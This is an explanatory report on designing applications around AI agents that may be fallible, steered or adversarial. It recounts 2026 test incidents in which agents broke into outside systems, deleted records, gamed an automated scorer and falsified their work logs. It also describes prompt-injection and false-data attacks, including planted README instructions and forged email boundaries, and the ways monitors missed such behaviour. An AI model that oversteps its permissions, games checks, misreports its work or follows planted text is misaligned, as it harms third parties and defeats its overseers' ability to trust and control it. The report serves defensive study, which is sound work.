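In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more serious cases, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during laboratory tests of hacking ability. The tests did not involve any customer's application. Investigators could read the models' written reasoning and experiment on the models, so they could examine why the models acted as they did more closely than Lemkin could.

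In OpenAI's case, agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

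Many of the agents had unintentionally impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Their main motive for attacking Hugging Face appeared to be learning how the scorer worked, and stealing the answers was a lesser one. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had solved each task. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some false output, all of it small in scale. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the most severe examples, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

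Whom the agent meant to deceive matters less to a developer. If the refund agent altered its log to pass an automated quality check, it would also mislead the staff who read the log.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they know of no important undisclosed redactions. Their account of the attacking agents' motives rests largely on what those agents wrote, but the agents' behaviour supports it, since most of their joint work before the attack went into fooling the scorer or hiding how they had done so.

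Anthropic's experience shows why written reasons need that kind of support. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. At first the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models kept writing that everything they could reach was simulated.

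Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth incident. It concluded that the models' statements about their beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It also found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness.

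Anthropic was most worried by the case of Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. To test whether the model's stated belief about whether the systems were real explained its actions, Anthropic restarted the run from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

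Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded users' data and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised they were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

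None of the four prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7's response to the added clues suggests that clear limits in a prompt can reduce overreaching, but Claude Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that a developer should not depend on such limits.

These tests are weak evidence about how often a customer's application would fail in the same way. Anthropic had told the models to carry out cyberattacks, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released versions have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

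The pattern could still appear elsewhere, because impossible tasks are common. A refund agent told to resolve every complaint faces one whenever a customer demands more than the agent is allowed to pay. In a simulated copy of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's earlier checks had not predicted any of this, because the company had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. A developer's tests of the refund agent could have the same gap if every test complaint has a permitted solution.

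### How many cases need an adversarial model?

The table gives the simplest explanation for each of the nine cases (the four product failures, OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's four incidents), using the five kinds of model described at the start. These explanations are judgements based on the published accounts, and several could change with more evidence.

| Case | Simplest explanation | What it leaves open |
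|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Fallible | Little of importance |
| EchoLeak | Steerable | Whether anyone used the flaw before Microsoft fixed it |
| Amazon Q | Tampered | Whether the agent would have obeyed the instruction |
| Replit | Fallible or overreaching | Why the agent gave false reports |
| OpenAI's agents | Overreaching | Why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Overreaching | How far its stated belief in a simulation was sincere |
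| Claude Opus 4.7 | Overreaching, with a mistake about what was allowed | Why it hardly questioned the mistake |
| Anthropic's research model | Overreaching, with a mistake about what was real | Why it stopped once but carried on in most reruns |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably overreaching | Most details, since Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Every case can be explained without assuming that the model was adversarial. Overreaching is the best explanation for the cases involving OpenAI's agents and Claude Mythos 5, and a plausible one for four other cases. The proportions mean little, because this is a selection of prominent cases and the unit of counting is arbitrary. For example, OpenAI's incident counts as one case, although about 700 agents took part in the attack.

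OpenAI's agents are the hardest to classify. They coordinated, hid evidence and in some cases ended their own runs to gather information for the group. An agent that gives up its own result is no longer simply pursuing its assigned task. The agents also defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure how well they could hack. One could reasonably say they were working against their developer's aims.

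The argument for calling the agents overreaching is that almost everything they did was meant to get a passing score on tasks that many of them could not complete honestly. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. An agent with an aim of its own would have had reason to act whether or not its task was possible.

Anthropic similarly reports finding no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. However, Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, and studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements did not always match its internal state. Both findings fit a model that justifies continuing its task, but they also show that the model's own account is unreliable.

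One of Anthropic's monitoring systems had the same difficulty. It checked the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Developers who use a second model to check an agent's reasoning, as LlamaFirewall does, should expect some failures of this kind even when the agent is only trying to finish its task.

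The absence of adversarial cases is weak evidence that adversarial models do not exist. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious as the four, but it was looking for models that had reached the internet. The search would not have found a model that quietly did worse work. Claude also carried out the second stage of the review, so it could have missed a fault it shared with the models under review. However, treating the lack of cases as a sign of successful hiding would repeat the weakness in OWASP's explanation for the shortage of prompt injection incidents, because no observation could count against either explanation.

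Most application developers could not identify an adversarial model from an incident, because they have only a log, the model's final message and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. But if they kept everything the model read, they can use Anthropic's method of changing one thing and running the case again. Suppose the refund agent makes eight payments of $50 on one complaint. The shop could run that ticket 200 times with a fake payment system, first as it was, then without the customer's attachments, and then with permission to refund the whole amount at once.

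If the split payments stop when the shop removes the attachments, something in them probably steered the agent or set off a hidden trigger. Trying the same attachments on another company's model might help show which, though models also differ in how easily an outsider can steer them. If the split payments stop only when the agent is allowed to pay the full amount, it was probably overreaching. An adversarial model might detect that the reruns are a test and handle all 200 correctly, which is also the result the shop would expect if the original failure was a rare mistake.

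## How do developers design an application around a model they do not trust?

Developers who do not trust a model let it propose actions and have ordinary code or a person decide whether to carry them out. Some also keep outsiders' text away from the model that proposes the actions. These designs stop most mistakes and outside attacks when the developer can say in advance which actions a task needs. They have greater drawbacks when the right action depends on something an outsider wrote.

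### Rules and permissions outside the model

The simplest design puts a small program between the model and its tools to check every tool call against fixed rules. Security engineers call this program a reference monitor. The shop's payment code acts as one when it blocks a refund larger than what the customer paid.

A monitor stops more harmful actions when its rules are narrower. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the weekly sales report to a colleague, Dana. A list of permitted tools has to include the email tool, so a planted instruction could still make the agent send the report to a stranger. A rule that allows only company addresses would prevent that, but the agent could still send the report to the wrong department. The narrowest rule permits only what this task requires, which is one email to Dana with the report attached.

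Developers can also limit the agent's permissions to those of the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking assistant whose user asks for a table for three and also asks about a friend's bookings that week. If the assistant logs in with an account that can read everyone's calendar, it may reveal the friend's bookings. If it logs in as the user, the calendar service denies access to the friend's calendar, whatever the model requests.

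Limiting the assistant to the user's own permissions doesn't help when the attacker is someone other than the user. A hotel could hide a line in its description telling the assistant to book an expensive suite, and the permission check would allow the booking because the user is allowed to make it.

### Tracking where text came from

Code can also take account of what the model has read. In taint tracking, the application labels each piece of data, and anything derived from that data inherits the label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common kinds of label. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret. When data is combined, the result takes the most restrictive label, so a summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is untrusted. Information-flow control uses these labels to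 restrict what data may influence and where it may go.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's top email to an attacker. The application labels that email untrusted when the agent opens it, and from then on a rule stops the agent from emailing outside addresses, even if nobody has recognised the malicious instruction.

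Another rule protects secrets. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, the agent may send text based on both documents only to Ben and Carol. This limits what an attacker can steal even after a planted instruction has worked.

The drawback is that labels spread. If the developer required trusted input for every outgoing email, the agent could not send the manager the summary, because the model would already have read an untrusted email.

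### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Developers can reduce the risk from malicious text by using two models. In the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model receives the user's request and can call tools but never receives untrusted text. A second model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user wants an email summarized and the summary sent to their manager. The application stores the second model's summary under a name such as "summary 1", and the first model calls the email tool to send "summary 1" to the manager. Ordinary code fills in the text when it sends the email. A malicious email could distort the summary, but it could not change the recipient or trigger another message.

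Some tasks require the acting model to have some information about the text. For example, if a user wants the agent to schedule a meeting when an email asks for one, the acting model's next step depends on whether any email does. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, can restrict the reading model's answer to yes or no. An attacker could still force a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but could not use that answer to pass a new instruction to the acting model.

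The refund agent could work similarly. The reading model would turn each ticket into an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and the acting model would receive only those two fields. A customer could still lie about the reason.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual LLM pattern among six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

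| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A chatbot fetches a link to a customer's last order | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | An assistant emails today's calendar to the user's boss | Change the text of the email |
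| Map-reduce | Separate copies of a model each read one document and give a restricted answer | An agent looks for invoices among many files | Get a file wrongly marked as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model reads and another acts | An agent finds an address in a document and writes to it | Supply a false address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside data | A program formats the calendar and emails it | Change the text of the email |
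| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | A customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount | Influence the search for a price |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues for its patterns by working through ten example applications, without running attacks on them. It also argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with the current class of language models, and it advises developers to build agents for particular jobs.

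### Asking a person first

OWASP and the six cyber agencies recommend that a person approve high-impact actions. This takes less of people's time when developers combine it with taint tracking. For example, an office assistant could send routine emails by itself and ask the user only when untrusted text might have influenced the message.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user could approve an outgoing email without noticing that an attacker has hidden stolen data in it using invisible characters.

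### How well enforcement worked in tests

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared monitors with defences meant to make the model itself resist attacks. In their threat model, the user's request is the only trusted statement of what should happen. An attacker can plant text in what the agent reads, including emails, web pages, files and database records. The attacker succeeds if the agent takes an action the request did not authorise, such as emailing a secret, deleting a file or changing a setting on industrial equipment.

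Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the monitor, its rules, the tools and the approval system are secure. They leave out denial of service and covert channels (hidden ways of leaking information).

They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 simulated tools. A separate program evaluated each run by what the tools had done. The agent used one of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They ran each combination of model and safeguard 156 times with an attack and 78 times without. The table lists the smaller model's result first.

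| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| A warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| A warning, and marks on untrusted text | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Marks on untrusted text, and a model that looks for attacks | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| Monitor with a list of permitted tools | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Monitor that also checks the details of each call | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
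| Monitor with permissions for the current task only, and a rule on confidential data | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |
| The narrowest monitor, marks and the detecting model together | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

The narrowest monitor worked even though the models were still easy to fool. With that monitor in place, they proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs.

With the monitor, the larger model completed no fewer ordinary tasks, and the smaller model completed more. Without a monitor, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of attack-free runs. The narrowest monitor blocked all of these actions, so the same rules protected against the model's own mistakes as well as against attackers steering it.

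The detecting model did even better on Qwen2.5-7B, where no attack succeeded. But the attacks were fixed texts that nobody rewrote to get past the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of those defences, the attack success rates reported from the original tests were near zero.

All 14 attacks that passed the narrowest monitor came from one task, in which planted text got the model to falsify a report on pressure readings. Writing the report was a permitted action. The attack probably worked every time on the larger model, since 156 runs over 13 tasks average 12 per task, and 12 attacks got through.

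The low success rates are partly due to the test's design. The monitor's permissions matched the list that the judging program used to identify unauthorised actions. A developer would have to write such a list and would probably leave gaps. The tests also didn't include any large commercial models, and Aljumaily and colleagues wrote all the tasks themselves.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never when FIDES enforced its rules. Separating the two models without enforcing the rules let 21 attacks through, because the acting model could still open the untrusted text.

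Complete protection meant that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Averaged over the four applications, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and FIDES with its rules completed about 50%. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment the user wanted. FIDES completed more tasks with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was better at working with stored text it could not see.

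The difference in cost between the two studies probably comes largely from their tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues could list the permitted actions for each task beforehand. In many of Costa and colleagues' tasks, the right action depended on the contents of an untrusted document.

### Where the agent finds the text

Labels have another advantage over relying on the model's judgement, because models follow instructions more often when they appear in some places than in others. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted identical instructions in different places and counted only the cases in which the agent read them. A coding agent using GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often when they were in a project's README or TODO file as when they were in a code or data file. When told to list the system's files covertly, the agent obeyed in 86% of cases if the instruction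 was in the README and 30% if it was in a data file. It never obeyed an instruction to delete a system file when the instruction was in any of these files, but it obeyed in about two thirds of cases when the instruction was in the user's prompt or a tool's description.

An application should label a file by who could have written it, even if it looks like official documentation. README files explain how to use a project, so an agent has some reason to take them seriously, but on many public projects strangers can propose changes to them.

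In tests of general tool use with GPT-4o, attacks also succeeded more often at the end of a document (51.2%) than at the start (39.5%). GPT-4o was most vulnerable to attacks in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to those in shared documents and calendar entries. A developer who screened only the riskiest sources for one model would therefore have to repeat the tests after changing models.

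Some newer models almost never followed the fixed text. GPT-5.6 did so in at most 0.6% of cases in each kind of task, and two Claude models in at most 2.6%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 67% of cases in the coding tests. These rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write attacks on GPT-4o, and its attacks also succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of 30 test cases where three standard attacks always failed.

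An agent that resists most attacks may still not warn anyone about them. In the tool-use tests, when attacks on GPT-5.4 failed, the agent ignored the attack text about twice as often as it rejected it.

### When the planted text gives no orders

Some attacks contain false information instead of commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes an email whose body includes text punctuated to look like the end of one message and the start of another from Alice. The mail program correctly treats all of it as body text, but the model may treat part of it as a second email from Alice. The punctuation does not have to be exact. Attacks on GPT-5.2 worked nearly as often with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

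An agent that accepts the false email continues the user's task and may act exactly as it would if Alice had written it. Safeguards that look for commands or a change of task therefore have little to detect. With no added safeguards, GPT-5.2 obeyed planted commands in 0.2% of 935 attacks but acted on false data in 49.1% of 108 attacks.

An input filter caught none of the 108 attacks. Fixing the agent's plan in advance reduced the attack success rate only to 40.7%, because the agent could still follow the plan using false data. Using separate models for reading and acting reduced it to 25.0%, but the reading model sometimes returned the attacker's value, which the acting model then used.

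Strict taint tracking stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Another defense added a random code that attackers could not guess to the names of genuine data fields. It cut the attack success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks.

### Is it possible to prevent injection altogether?

False data is hard to stop because an agent often cannot check what it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this makes some errors unavoidable. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real, but it cannot tell that from the wording.

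Their proof compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. If the agent pays with probability *p*, it must do so in both situations, because it cannot tell them apart. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to one:

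*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

An agent that paid 30% of such claims would pay 30% of the false ones and refuse 70% of the genuine ones. A better model with the same information would have the same problem.

The proof is valid, so the argument depends on its premises, mainly that the two situations still look identical after the agent has made every check available to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this may not be true in every application. If the agent can look up approvals in a reliable finance system, it will find that the invented one is missing. But a shop may have no record of whether a kettle arrived broken or the customer dropped it. They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents work more independently, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

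The proof also assumes that the right action in each situation is settled, though people sometimes dispute it. It applies to humans as well as language models, since a clerk with the same email and no way to check it would face the same choice.

A strong argument against relying on filters is that one reading only the email has less information than the agent and cannot check what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, one email falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and neither email used typical attack phrases. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

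They also had a model rewrite emails until an assistant using Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply that the user had not authorised. This succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user. The test shows how easily such messages can mislead the assistant, but the setup had no monitor, and the developer had told the assistant to act without asking the user. Code that searched the user's real sent mail for the quoted message would have exposed the trick.

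The proof also applies to limits enforced in code, because a rule must likewise allow both situations or block both. A shop that banned refunds would block honest claims along with false ones. But the proof does not account for how much harm each error does. A developer can check the claims that have reliable records and choose the less harmful error for the rest. The shop might pay unverifiable claims of up to $20 and send larger ones to staff, with a daily cap in case many of the small claims are false.

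Rules can also prevent errors that involve no deception. In another test, an email thread contained two requests. The agent could carry out one on its own, but needed its employer's approval for the other, which was to message an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the message without approval in 65% of 100 scenarios. When the employer stated that outside messages needed approval, it still sent the message in 12%. An email tool that refused outside addresses without approval would have blocked all of these messages.

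### What the safeguards cost

A developer can recover some of the lost usefulness by giving the agent a narrower job, but approval and enforcement also take work.

Approval takes staff time. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a system that combined the narrowest monitor, taint tracking and human approval, and it produced 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. At that rate the shop's 10,000 tickets would produce 5,700 requests a day. If each took two minutes, the shop would need about 24 full-time reviewers.

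Tired reviewers also make mistakes. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the reviewer caught at most 90% of bad requests, and fewer as requests accumulated. Even at a steady 90%, an attacker who could trigger ten bad requests would have a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. When approval was the only safeguard, a model under an attacker's full control always got a severe action approved eventually. Automatically refusing every request after the first in each task cut the attacker's success rate to 17%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. The simulation used assumed rather than measured reviewer behavior, so these figures illustrate how approval can fail but not how often it would.

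The approval message can mislead the user. Choi and colleagues posted a comment on a software project that appeared to come from one of its maintainers and contained a malicious command. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) asked for permission before running the command, but described it as the maintainer's fix. A user who relied on that explanation would have had little reason to refuse.

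Enforcement takes careful engineering. Aljumaily and colleagues listed 33 attack variants that use tricks such as extra recipients and disguised web addresses. A simple version of the monitor that checks the details of each call would let 18 through, and a careful version would let six through. In tests with real models, the two versions performed about equally because the attacks in those tests did not use such tricks. A developer who tested only simple attacks could therefore conclude that the simple version was good enough.

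Existing tools can have gaps too. Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL, a research system that combines separate models with taint tracking, and 23.1% of their false-data attacks succeeded in its normal mode. This was partly because CaMeL dropped the "untrusted" label when the reading model extracted a value. They reported this to CaMeL's developers as a bug.

Even a perfect monitor allows harm through permitted actions, such as the falsified pressure report or a refund to a customer who lies about a broken kettle. Stricter checks on tool calls will not help, because the task requires those calls. In the pressure example, the developer could have ordinary code copy the sensor readings into the report and let the model write only the commentary. Planted text could still make the commentary misleading, but the reader would have the correct figures next to it.

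## Is treating the model itself as a possible adversary spreading?

Talk of the model as a possible adversary spread during 2026, but there is much less evidence that practice changed. Executives, consultants and security writers described AI agents as insider risks, usually meaning agents that make mistakes or that outsiders have hijacked. A few application developers went further and designed their systems on the assumption that an agent might misuse anything it can access. Even these developers wrote little in their published threat models about a model that hides its own aims.

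### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, from weakest to strongest:

1. Executives and vendors call models insider threats. This costs them nothing, and they may be thinking of any of the five kinds of model.
2. Published guidance lists a threat that needs no outside attacker. OWASP's T7 and ASI10 and the six agencies' guidance already do this, but guidance shows what experts recommend, which may differ from what developers do.
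3. A developer's own threat model names the model as a possible cause of harm.
4. The application's safeguards would hold even if the model acted against its developer on purpose.

Strong safeguards don't show why a developer added them. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, for example, restricted their agents mainly to make them reliable. Safeguards are evidence of a change in thinking only if the developer also gives the model's own behaviour as a reason. Showing a trend would require grading similar applications in different years, which none of the surveys described earlier did.

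### What people mean by an insider

Companies use the term "insider threat" for harm done through legitimate access, whether or not the insider is disloyal. The insider might be an employee who is stealing from the company, or a loyal one who emails a file to the wrong person or whose password a criminal has stolen.

In a recorded conversation shown at a Commonwealth Bank conference in Sydney in November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "We need to treat some of these models as insider risk," according to The Queenslander's *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026). He described outside attacks as a separate problem.

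In an essay the month before, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) wrote that companies should treat models this way "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. His reasoning covers fallible, steerable and tampered models. He set aside alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match those of the people it works for.

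Some of his advice would still help against an adversarial model. He says no model should check its own work, or control both what a system does and the evidence people use to judge it. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, and tells buyers that they remain responsible despite a provider's assurances.

News coverage made Nadella's position sound stronger. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle, says he wants companies to treat powerful models as potential "insider threats" and to keep agents from "going rogue", but neither phrase is in his essay.

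Other writers also use the insider comparison without suggesting disloyalty. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) took the November remark as advice to give each agent an identity, limited authority and a log. Neely points out that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are different questions. That limit would apply even to a perfectly honest analyst. McKinsey warns that poorly aligned "digital insiders" may do harm by accident, but mentions deliberate harm only from agents that someone has compromised.

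The trade press took up the phrase after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, used the break-in to argue that traditional security controls are not enough for software that can improvise while using legitimate credentials. That comes close to describing an overreaching model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* gives more familiar examples, such as an HR agent with an unnecessary scripting tool and a research agent that passes on instructions from a malicious web page.

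According to Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, Google DeepMind decided in June to treat its own agents as potential insider threats. But the company found that most of the behaviour its monitors flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, not malice.

Many of the people who use the phrase "insider threat" have a commercial interest in it. Microsoft, for example, sells both security software and AI agents. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) adds that Nadella's advice leaves buyers with the cost and the liability. The advice may still be good, but vendors would have reasons to talk about insiders even if no developer had changed a threat model. The phrase's popularity is therefore a poor measure of how many developers treat the model as a possible adversary.

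### Developers who name the model as a possible cause

Developers who build on other companies' models provide better evidence. The bluntest statement comes from Cohen (2026), the maker of NanoClaw, an open-source assistant built on Anthropic's software for agents. Cohen writes in *Don't trust AI agents* that developers should treat agents as "untrusted and potentially malicious", whether they are worried about prompt injection, a model trying to escape its sandbox, or something nobody has thought of yet. Cohen names the model itself as a possible source of harm only in passing, and the article promotes NanoClaw over a rival, OpenClaw.

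GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives the threat model for Agentic Workflows, a product that runs coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot on customers' projects without live supervision. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the channels it is allowed to use. Most of the examples involve planted instructions. But GitHub also warns that agents have many tricks and will try to accomplish their tasks "by any means", which describes a model that oversteps its limits.

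The Apache Magpie threat model (2026) makes a narrower assumption. Magpie is a set of instructions and tools for running agents that do jobs such as sorting security reports and reviewing code for open-source projects. The threat model, which the maintainers reviewed in November 2026, calls the language model a "semi-trusted executor" that follows instructions but can make mistakes and be steered by what it reads. Its list of adversaries includes a "steered agent", which can write any command and change any file that its sandbox allows.

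Magpie's threat model excludes a malicious model provider. It includes no assumption about a model that has acquired aims its provider never intended. The provider of such a model would not be malicious, and the model would not be a steered agent, because nothing it read would have caused its behaviour.

Some developers arrive at similar safeguards while saying they trust the model. *Bonus*, a page from a course on LangChain's Deep Agents framework, gives the rule as "trust the LLM, enforce at the boundary". Developers who follow it control which tools the agent has and what those tools can reach, rather than relying on the model to police itself. Cohen tells developers never to trust the agent but recommends much the same controls, so what developers say about trusting the model is a poor guide to how well their applications are protected.

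Cohen and GitHub published their accounts in February and March, months before the Hugging Face break-in and Nadella's essay, so neither can explain these two examples. The examples are also not all independent, since Microsoft owns GitHub.

### Would their safeguards hold?

Suppose a project uses GitHub's product to correct its documentation whenever a user reports an error. The agent runs in an isolated container that holds no passwords or keys, and a separate program supplies the key when the agent contacts its model. The agent can read the project but can only save proposed changes. After it finishes, ordinary code checks that the workflow permits each kind of change, limits how many there are, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. A second agent also checks for malicious code and must approve the changes before they are submitted.

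GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes isolation that is meant to hold even if an attacker completely takes over the agent's container, unless the parts that enforce the isolation have a flaw. The same barriers would restrict an agent with aims of its own.

The second agent is a weaker safeguard. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first with different instructions, so it might let through a security flaw that the first had hidden in a useful change. Customers can add conventional scanners, which don't use that engine but find only the kinds of flaw they are designed to recognise. The decision to accept the change might then rest with whoever reviews it. GitHub also leaves covert channels out of its threat model, so it does not promise to stop an agent that encodes private information in the wording of a public comment.

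The risk also depends on the customer's settings. In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, a demonstration in which a message on a public project steered an agent that could read private projects and post public comments. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* concludes that GitHub's layers of defence do not make an overly broad login harmless. An adversarial model with that access could have done the same thing without the message.

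NanoClaw gives each agent its own container, which it destroys after use. It also keeps the list of folders that agents may see where they cannot edit it. A hostile agent could still misuse whatever the user had shared with it. For example, an agent with write access to a folder of work documents could put false figures in them, and those would remain after the container was destroyed. Cohen accepts that the design does not eliminate risk.

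Magpie relies more on people. An agent has to propose every change and wait for approval, and it can draft emails but not send them. These rules would stop an adversarial agent only if the approval prompts were on and the person approving its work noticed a problem. The maintainers generally do not support turning the prompts off for tasks that change anything, but Magpie cannot detect when someone has. Another rule forbids a project's custom settings from weakening Magpie's safety rules, and the maintainers rely on the model to apply it.

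Many agents are less protected by default than these three. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that most agent software comes with some kind of sandbox, but that users often have to switch it on, as in Claude Code and OpenClaw. Sophos sells security products, but anyone can check these settings.

The table grades this evidence on the scale above. The grades are judgements based on what each developer has published.

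| Evidence | Grade | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nadella's statements and the trade press | 1 | Mostly about mistakes and hijacked agents |
| OWASP's lists and the six agencies' guidance | 2 | Doesn't show what developers do |
| Apache Magpie | 3, for mistakes and steering | Says nothing about a model with its own aims |
| NanoClaw | 3, and 4 for data the user has not shared | Shared data remains exposed |
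| GitHub Agentic Workflows | 3, and 4 for keys and direct changes to a project | A well-hidden flaw in a proposed change could get through |

Three products cannot show how common the practice is, especially since developers who take security seriously are more likely to publish a threat model.

### Do agents only inherit old risks?

Some practitioners think the talk of insiders distracts from the more ordinary problem of poorly controlled access. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them* describes how this access builds up. Companies copy permissions from one employee to the next, people keep old access when they change jobs, and nobody reviews files that someone once shared "temporarily". Employees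 may never come across the exposed files, but an agent can bring them up in an ordinary search.

Suppose the shop gave its refund agent a login copied from a manager who has since left, and the login still opens the payroll folder. An employee asks the agent about a colleague's refund decisions, and the reply includes the colleague's salary. The shop needs to remove the agent's access to payroll, whatever the agent's motives.

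This view fits GitLost well. It also gives developers a sensible place to start, because removing unnecessary access usually takes little work and limits the damage from all five kinds of model. But an agent that can break into other systems is not confined to the access it inherits. The view therefore does not explain the 2026 test incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into systems that nobody had given them access to.

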